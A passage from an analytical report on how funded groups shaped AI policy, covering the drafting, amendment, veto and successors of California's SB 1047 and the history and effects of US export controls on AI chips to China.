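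The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without retaliation. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. Researchers had recommended updating compute thresholds, and under the bill a state agency would have updated the 10^26 figure every year from 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member board.

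The bill's figure of 10^26 matches the one in Biden's executive order, and its definition of a large computing cluster repeats the order's almost word for word. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that the bill was trying to "pick up where the Biden executive order left off". The order therefore deserves some credit for the number, but the decision to use compute came earlier. In September 2023, over a month before Biden signed the order, Wiener published an outline bill, SB 294, to invite comments. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* describes duties that depended on the computing power used to train a model, but gives no figure.

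### How the amendments weakened it

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the bill was stricter in the spring. The bill had no $100 million minimum, and it also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if developers could expect them to perform as well as models above that threshold. Developers had to certify under penalty of perjury that they could rule out dangerous capabilities, or else work under extra safeguards. They could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards and review the developers' certificates.

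Wiener removed most of this in stages. He added the $100 million minimum in response to complaints from start-ups. In August he dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, partly because Anthropic doubted that California could run such a body well and partly because the state had a large budget deficit. Calvin lists the other concessions in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the perjury clause and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They also allowed the attorney general to seek fines from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

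The limit on fines was probably the biggest concession the bill's supporters made, because the state could no longer fine a company just for skipping its tests. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. For a model just above the bill's minimum training cost, that is $10 million, a fiftieth of the smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply, and could sue for damages after an accident.

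A few changes strengthened the bill. The final version required developers to publish their safety protocols, which they previously had to submit only to the state. It also required an annual outside audit under binding rules, whereas the spring version had called for audits "as appropriate". An evaluator who calls the August bill a watered-down success should therefore specify which of these provisions the funder wanted.

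### Who wrote it and who paid them

In California, an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means it helped write the bill and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research group led by Dan Hendrycks. Another was Encode Justice, now called Encode, which began as a youth movement. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the public to share in the gains from AI.

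The link between funded groups and the text is much clearer for SB 1047 than for Biden's order, where RAND's role emerged through press reports and a hostile senator's letter. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener published his outline, looked for organisations to turn it into full legislation, and worked with the three sponsors on the technical detail. The policy analyst Dean Ball, one of the bill's sharpest critics, writes in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety drafted the bill "in all but name". When both sides agree that a group wrote much of a bill, an evaluator can treat its authorship as largely settled.

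It is less clear who persuaded Wiener to act. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Wiener had been attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, and a former girlfriend of Alexander's once explained AI risk to Wiener at someone's request. Wiener's September 2023 outline already included safety plans, liability, a compute threshold and identity checks by cloud companies. He had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Without the sponsors, Wiener would probably still have introduced some bill on catastrophic risk, though perhaps a vaguer one that was easier to defeat.

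The blog also credits Economic Security's network with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and suggests someone made a deal to add it to the bill. But CalCompute was already in the 2023 outline, which Wiener's office traced to a proposal from Stanford. Either the group was involved before Wiener went looking for partners, or it took up an idea he already had. Even in a well-documented case, people close to a campaign can misattribute its ideas.

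Open Philanthropy made four known grants to the Center for AI Safety before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures lists $1.43 million in February 2023, mostly for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and its *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records $4.03 million that April. The last was an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, which Open Philanthropy (2023) described as about a year of operating support. The four grants total about $12.5 million, more than the "nearly $10m" in Ball's article.

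All of this money went to the research centre, not its lobbying affiliate. Open Philanthropy had also decided to end its support before the campaign began, so it was hardly funding the centre to get SB 1047 passed. Its money did, however, build up the organisation that Wiener turned to. The recorded gift that most closely matches the lobbying is the $1 million that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave to the Action Fund in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* gives only the year, so the money may have arrived after the veto.

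The other two sponsors had a different funder, the Omidyar Network, which is the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Encode's founder said in 2023 that the network was the group's main source of funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* lists Economic Security Project Action among the network's grantees, though those grants may have started after the bill did. In 2024 the network also joined two other foundations in buying nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated. SB 1047 therefore had at least three funders behind it, and an evaluator working for any one of them has to account for the contributions of the other two.

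### The fight over the bill

The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Several prominent academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, also opposed it, as did three Democrats in Congress from the San Francisco area, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

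Anthropic was neutral on the bill at first and asked for changes, and Wiener made a good part of them. According to Fortune (2024), the company then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, but that it still worried about overly broad enforcement and heavy reporting duties. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Anthropic as a supporter, which may overstate its position.

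Ball objected that a small movement had captured a senator. He argued that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed the bill, and that Wiener and the movement already had a relationship through housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want more homes built, including $500,000 to one that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball also pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that might sell compliance services if SB 1047 passed.

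The housing grants help to explain why the movement had access to Wiener, but he could agree with it on housing and still reject its views on AI. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake in the company after reporters raised it. Opposition outside effective altruism was much less uniform than Ball claimed. The service workers' union already supported the bill when he wrote, and Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Ball's point about the drafting is stronger, because legislators relied heavily on people who had thought about AI risk for years and who shared many assumptions.

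The most substantive disagreement was over open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Suppose Meta finds that a future model can break into power grids, trains it to refuse such requests, and then publishes the weights. If someone easily removes the safeguard and causes a blackout, Meta might be liable under SB 1047. Ball expected this to gradually end frontier open models. Calvin replied that developers only had to take reasonable care, and that the models people were building on in 2024, including Meta's largest, had cost well under $100 million to train. He accepted that the case was hard. If the safeguard is that easy to remove, "reasonable care" might rule out publishing the weights at all, an outcome Ball feared and some supporters wanted.

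Other objections were weaker. Li argued that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI, and Pelosi cited her, but in the final text the rule applied only to copies the developer controlled. Some opponents warned that founders would go to prison, but perjury requires a deliberate lie, and Wiener had by then deleted the perjury clause. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or $1 million to $9 million for a model that costs $100 million to train. A company that can pay for the training can probably afford that, though the estimate comes from a sponsor of the bill.

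In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out that ordinary negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to harm others, which both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 tended to neglect. The bill would have spelled out what that duty meant for frontier models and let the state act before an accident, at least through the courts. On this reading, it was a smaller step than either side suggested.

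### Newsom's reasons

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted most of the case for acting. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was deployed in a risky setting.

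Newsom rejected the compute threshold itself, the part of the bill most closely tied to funded research. His argument has some merit, because a protein-design model could be dangerous even if it were trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations. But almost nobody in the debate was asking him to regulate smaller models, and the bill's opponents had insisted that it not cover them. Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

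Alexander, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, thinks Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were a cover. He points to the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and lobbied against SB 1047. Newsom could plausibly have listened to an old ally, but the bill's supporters have a motive to blame money for its defeat. The veto message is better evidence of what Newsom was willing to defend in public than of why he vetoed the bill.

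### What came back

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise on frontier AI. Alexander compared this to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer, but the group did produce a report. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured outside evaluation and warned against using compute alone to decide whom to regulate.

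Wiener had started 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and CalCompute. After the report appeared, he added disclosure requirements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, despite the veto message.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, at about the same time as a similar Illinois law, SB 315, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

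| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Changed: developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | New York also uses $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety plan | Required | Kept | Kept in both |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Required | Dropped | Dropped from New York's final text |
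| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped | Restored in Illinois, every year from 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Changed: within 15 days | 72 hours in New York |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | Changed: $1 million | $1 million in New York |

SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the new board and the identity checks by cloud companies. It also dropped audits, though a draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would have required them from 2030.

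California kept compute as the trigger for its rules on frontier models, which apply only to developers that exceed 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that every such developer has to publish a report on each new model, whatever its revenue. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a full safety framework. This revenue test protects small companies more reliably than a test based on training cost, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train one of the most capable models in the world and still escape the heavier duties.

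The maximum fines fell as well. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for one model could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking the disclosure rules before anyone gets hurt, which the final version of SB 1047 did not allow. Someone who thinks early enforcement matters more than heavy fines could reasonably prefer SB 53 on this point.

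### How the score changes with the date

An evaluator would have judged the campaign a failure in December 2024 and a partial success at the end of 2025. By the first date, the sponsors had spent a year on a bill that never became law and had made powerful enemies. Of the ten main elements in SB 1047 (the compute trigger, safety plan, release ban, shutdown, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, checks on cloud customers, the board and CalCompute), SB 53 contained five in some form by the second date. Illinois added a sixth, audits, in 2026.

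The ten elements are not equally important, so six out of ten is a worse result than it sounds. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was the only rule that could by itself have kept a dangerous model off the market, and credit for CalCompute does not make up for losing it. Funders that mainly wanted transparency got most of what they paid for, but those that wanted the state to be able to stop a release got almost nothing.

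Some funders measure success by counting the bills that become law. An executive at the Omidyar Network told Pluribus News that "a very immediate metric of success is how many bills we can get signed". The network endorsed 17 Californian AI bills in 2025 and later withdrew one endorsement. Newsom signed nine, including SB 53. The network's grantee the Tech Oversight Project got six of its seven bills through, and another grantee's project got four of twelve through. These totals don't show how many of the bills would have passed without the endorsements, and they include a social media warning label and a law on catastrophic risk with equal weight. By this measure, the SB 1047 campaign would have scored zero in 2024, even if it made SB 53 possible.

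### Did the bill cause its successors?

SB 53 can be traced back to SB 1047 almost step by step. Newsom set up the expert group as part of his response to SB 1047, and the senator behind that bill then used the group's report to expand a new bill, which Newsom signed. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. The text of New York's RAISE Act also shows a connection to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used SB 1047's pair of triggers, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, at a time when no American law contained them. Whoever drafted it had almost certainly read the vetoed bill.

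This is strong evidence that SB 1047 shaped the later laws, but some version of those laws might have passed without it. By 2024 the leading developers had already promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to test their models and publish safety policies. Such promises are politically easy for legislators to turn into law. Voters were worried about AI, Congress was doing nothing, and the EU's code of practice had set out very similar duties two months before Newsom signed SB 53. A large developer that already had to write a safety framework for the EU had little reason to fight hard against publishing one in California.

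Most of the AI bills that states considered in these years dealt with deepfakes, discrimination, children or jobs. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills aimed at specific, known risks. Public concern explains why California would pass laws on AI, but it is a much weaker explanation for a law about catastrophes caused by frontier models. Someone had to put that subject on the agenda, and SB 1047 brought it a great deal of attention.

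If California had a 70% chance of enacting a frontier safety law by the end of 2026 with the SB 1047 campaign and a 45% chance without it, the credit formula gives the campaign a share of about 36%. The two probabilities are guesses, but the result seems a fair reading of the evidence. The share should be higher for the compute threshold and the structure of the safety plan, and lower for the general idea of disclosure. The campaign's funders would then have to divide it with Wiener, the expert group and whoever paid for the work on SB 53 itself.

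Some of the credit may belong to opponents. Days after the veto, Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and asked whether audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules might each win agreement. SB 53 followed much of this advice. Some supporters of SB 1047 had warned technology companies that it was the best deal they would ever get and that angrier people would write the next bill, but California's next bill was milder. A modest transparency bill might therefore have passed in 2024, in which case the sponsors lost a year by asking for more. It is equally possible that Newsom and the companies accepted SB 53 only because they had seen SB 1047.

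### The opposition it helped to organise

Calvin thought that many opponents of SB 1047 cared less about its details than about preventing state regulation of AI models before other states copied California. Their later actions fit this view. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force, but whether it lasts now depends partly on judges and Congress.

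Federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, would have had supporters without SB 1047. States were considering hundreds of AI bills by 2025, and companies had an interest in a single national rule. The fight over SB 1047 probably made the push for preemption faster and better organised. Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's loudest opponent in 2024, became a main backer of Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. For comparison, the Omidyar Network had put a little over $10 million into Californian groups and companies in the previous year and a half. An evaluator who attributes part of SB 53 to the SB 1047 campaign should also attribute part of this backlash to it.

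Supporters of regulation also organised. Encode paid for polling and mass text messages in Utah, a Republican state, to defend a safety bill that the White House opposed. Before the 2026 elections, Public First Action, a group whose donors included Anthropic, financed political committees that backed candidates in favour of AI safety. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of this money came from other, anonymous donors. If those candidates pass laws, nobody outside the group will know whose grant to credit.

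Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and WilmerHale (November 2026), in "The 2026 Midterms and AI", expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer (November 2026), in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly despite their larger budget and that the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI seemed to decide few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won by wide margins, so any group that had mostly backed them could easily have a good record. Transformer also considers strong federal legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need Trump's signature. A federal law could override the state laws, which would help or hurt SB 1047's supporters depending on whether it is closer to the bill Newsom vetoed or the one he signed.

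## US export controls on AI chips

Export controls limit the hardware that foreign AI developers can buy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Several of the officials behind this policy came from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded, and they acted before most of Washington took much interest in AI. People who want to reduce the risks from AI still disagree about whether the controls help.

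### What the first rules covered

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Exporters need a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits, and from 2022 BIS's policy was to refuse almost all applications. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a "blanket presumption of denial". The rule also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.

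The controls cover chips for data centres, where companies train and run large AI models. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, Heim, then at GovAI, explains that tanks and rockets use different chips, which are closer to the one in a washing machine.

The October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, because a ban on chips alone would have left China free to buy the machines and make its own chips. For foreign-made equipment, the United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important machines, rather than claiming the same power it claimed over foreign-made chips.

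The first version also had a large gap because it covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia therefore made versions with slower connections and sold them in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train its V3 model, which surprised American competitors. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size.

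The 2023 revision also extended the presumption of denial to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in those places now needed a licence to buy the chips anywhere in the world. A Chinese company could no longer legally buy them through a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence, though it could still rent time on chips owned by someone else.

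### A worldwide system that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put most of the world under a licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes some of the exceptions. Small amounts of computing power could go almost anywhere. Companies from the United States and certain allies could get a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere except in countries under an arms embargo.

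The rule also controlled exports of some models' weights, using a threshold of 10^26 operations. In an April 2023 list, Muehlhauser, the funder's AI governance director, had proposed export controls on powerful models, with a different threshold. Anyone counting adopted policies could therefore have scored these controls as a success for an idea he had backed.

Any success would have been short-lived. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which technology companies and allied governments had protested. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

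The older controls on China remained in force. The Washington Examiner writes that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", but that is true only of the Diffusion Rule. An evaluator who relied on this sentence would wrongly conclude that the whole policy had ended.

Trump loosened the controls on China, though not consistently. In April 2025 he banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits, and in July he reversed the ban. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026), and the US government takes a 25% cut of the sales.

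A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the policy again. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS sets the limit using a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with. The limit is 12 million, or around 760 H200s, which score about 15,800 each. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies.

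According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule came out during a dispute over Megaspeed, a Chinese company. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Megaspeed's deals for Nvidia chips reportedly totaled $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. A sudden event explains the rule's timing better than any think tank's paper does, as it did when testing returned after Claude Mythos.

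### The people from Georgetown

For the 2022 controls, the relevant grantee is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where both Matheny and Buchanan worked before they joined the White House. CSET opened in 2019 to study what new technologies mean for national security. The Examiner reports that it had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy by 2021, more than eight times the 2025 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

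In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says a small group arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He names himself, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Chhabra and Khan had also worked at CSET. A 2020 paper on scaling laws by researchers who later founded Anthropic had helped persuade Buchanan, as had OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in May of that year.

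Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, let the group make its case while the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the White House's attention. Persuading the rest of the government took until 2022. In one meeting a colleague addressed Buchanan as "Professor Buchanan" and told him he had worked out the theory, but "what we're doing here is practice". Buchanan thinks the theory was the easier part, since he and others had published it in 2019 and 2020.

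An evaluator who searched the 2022 rule for sentences from CSET's papers would therefore miss CSET's influence. The ideas reached the rule because the people who held them took government jobs. This kind of influence is harder to trace than the shared wording between *Frontier AI Regulation* and Biden's executive order, but it may be more powerful, because officials can answer objections during a year of meetings between agencies.

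The policy's critics give much the same account. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the October 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, whose members and alumni had written about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. Buchanan is proud of the controls and Jacobin thinks they were dangerous, so their agreement about who pushed for them is good evidence. But "directed" goes too far, because former staff can share their old employer's views without taking instructions from it.

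The timing also supports the claim that the group had influence. Officials had spent nearly two years preparing the controls, which came out a month before ChatGPT. The public excitement that followed ChatGPT therefore can't explain them, though it helps explain Biden's order and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

How much credit Open Philanthropy deserves is a separate question. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in the White House, under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy therefore didn't fund his work on the controls. At most, it funded the two years before, when several future officials worked at the same place, learned about chips, and became known to people who were hiring. Buchanan had been interested in AI since 2014 or 2015, years before CSET existed, and might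 well have reached the same job from another university.

### Would Washington have done it anyway?

The US government was already restricting Chinese technology before this group arrived. The first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it cut the company off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop the equipment maker ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and blacklisted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Even with no one from CSET, the Biden administration would have inherited these policies and a Congress in which both parties wanted more of them.

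Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", meaning that officials could support them without expecting AI to match human abilities across the board. The administration justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of powerful computers. A China hawk who didn't share the funder's particular worries might therefore have proposed the controls anyway.

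However, a policy can make sense to many people who would never have thought of it. Earlier administrations had mostly targeted particular Chinese companies. The 2022 rule cut all of China off from the kind of chip that AI developers were buying in large numbers, at a time when few officials understood why those chips mattered. Buchanan thinks technical knowledge is very important in such fields because the supply chain is so complicated. A technical expert may be inclined to overrate such knowledge, but the view fits a rule that depends on details such as how fast chips exchange data.

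The group's credit then depends on the deadline used to define the outcome. Suppose a countrywide ban on top AI chips had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2022 with people from CSET in the White House, and a 20% chance without them. The credit formula gives them 60%. But ChatGPT would have drawn attention to these chips anyway. If the chance of such a ban by the end of 2024 was 90% with them and 75% without them, their credit for that outcome is only 17%. On these invented figures, they mainly brought the policy forward by a year or two.

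The controls had the most gaps in the first of those years, because Nvidia could sell its slightly slower chips to China until October 2023. Buchanan says that, given another chance, he would have used the 2023 measure from the start, acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), and been tougher on chipmaking equipment. His interviewer mentions a chart showing that exports of this equipment to China doubled after the controls began. China may well have taken the controls as a warning and stocked up.

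### Why the controls might reduce risk

The simplest argument for the controls is that frontier training needs many chips, so a country with far fewer of them falls behind. A wider lead lets American developers spend some of it on safety without a Chinese company overtaking them. Buchanan makes a modest version of this argument, saying that the best defence of the policy is that it "buys us time" and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He was speaking mostly about using AI for national security, but the point is even more important for safety. Sullivan's stated aim in 2022 was as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, which is not the same as using a lead to go more slowly.

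Heim has another reason for supporting controls. Developers might move abroad if the United States required them to get a licence and follow safety rules before training a frontier model. Export controls could prevent that by allowing chip sales only to countries that enforce the same rules, or as Heim puts it, "you only get these chips if you follow these rules". The controls would then be part of a system for governing AI everywhere, including in the United States.

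So far, the export controls have not worked the way Heim proposed. The United States does not require a licence to train a frontier model, and the controls restrict chip sales mainly by the buyer's nationality. A careless company in a friendly country can therefore get chips that a careful company in Beijing cannot. Some of the infrastructure for Heim's plan exists, but the benefit he describes is still hypothetical.

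### How much computing power China has

The controls have limited Chinese chip production. In September 2026, Somala and Bye estimated for the research group Epoch AI that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). They expect big improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because the controls restrict its main ways of expanding.

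At its conference that month, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The comparison with Nvidia leaves out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, so China's total is higher than Huawei's.

Smugglers have brought a great many foreign-made chips into China, so comparing production alone does not settle the question. In *No Red Flags*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips.

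Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this gap is innocent. Taiwan records where it ships goods and China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. But the prices are suspicious, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the only servers the researchers know of that are that expensive contain AI chips. They estimate that this trade was worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

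That makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but the total is less certain. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis sells the private data behind much of its estimate. SemiAnalysis also thinks the largest source of diverted chips is re-exports from the United States, which these figures don't cover. Even half the estimated amount would far exceed the legal trade. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts recent H200 deliveries at about 10,000 each for several large Chinese internet companies.

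Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, or build data centres in the United States and use them from home, without smuggling anything. Buchanan recalls that the best objection to the controls was that BIS had too little money to enforce them, though he never heard anyone make it at the time. He didn't accept it, but the smuggling estimates suggest it deserved more weight.

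There is less evidence on the models themselves. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* reports that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, put China three to six months behind the US. His estimate warrants some caution because he had campaigned for H200 sales to China, and a small gap makes the controls look pointless. Still, few people would now put the gap at several years.

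A gap of a few months between American and Chinese models is compatible with almost any view of the controls. Perhaps they do little, because Chinese engineers get more from each chip. Perhaps they would have done much more without smuggling, or perhaps China would have caught up by now if it could buy chips freely. If the controls account for half of a six-month gap, they have delayed China by three months. That delay could matter a lot at a critical moment, but only if American developers used it to make their models safer.

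The lead may also matter more for running models than for training them. A company with a twenty-fifth of the chips might still train one excellent model, but serve it to far fewer customers or run far fewer copies of it for research. Measuring the lead by the number of months between the best models would not capture this difference.

### Why the controls might increase risk

Critics expect the controls to help China's own chip industry by removing its strongest competitor. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Every Chinese developer that moves to Huawei's chips brings Huawei revenue and helps it improve its software. If developers keep switching, the United States may lose the leverage it has only while China still wants American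 chips.

Beijing's response to the H200 supports this argument. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of them for 2026, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, according to Euronews. But the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the United States had already allowed their export. In November, after $2.4 billion of sales in a single quarter, Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments without giving a reason.

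China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips since well before 2022, so the controls don't explain all of this. Critics need to show how much of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway, just as funders need to show whether the policy would have. The short-term effect is also the opposite of what critics fear, since Chinese developers have less computing power than Washington was willing to sell them while 600,000 powerful chips sit in a warehouse. Whether the controls backfire depends on whether Chinese factories can eventually make up the difference, which Somala and Bye estimate won't happen before 2030.

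The diplomatic evidence is mixed too. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures over the November rule. It also reports that China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which electronics companies need, and that the suspension was due to expire that month. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought China had to stop a "spiral" of new controls.

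Yet the US and Chinese governments have kept talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, days after the US announced its new rule, Xi Jinping met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. Four years of chip controls have not prevented every agreement, and they may have given the US something to offer in negotiations.

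The agreements of 2026 are poor evidence on whether the United States and China could still agree to limit how powerful a model either may train. A channel for reporting incidents requires little of either country, whereas a training limit would require each to accept inspections by a rival. The export controls also give China a reason to suspect that any such limit is another way to hold it back.

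### Disagreement among people worried about AI

Anthropic, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. The company benefits when foreign competitors have fewer chips, but plenty of researchers without shares in an AI company also agree that the controls should stay. In January 2025, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* that neither the United States nor China could win an AI arms race, that rogue groups with advanced AI were a greater danger than China, and that the two governments should work together on safety.

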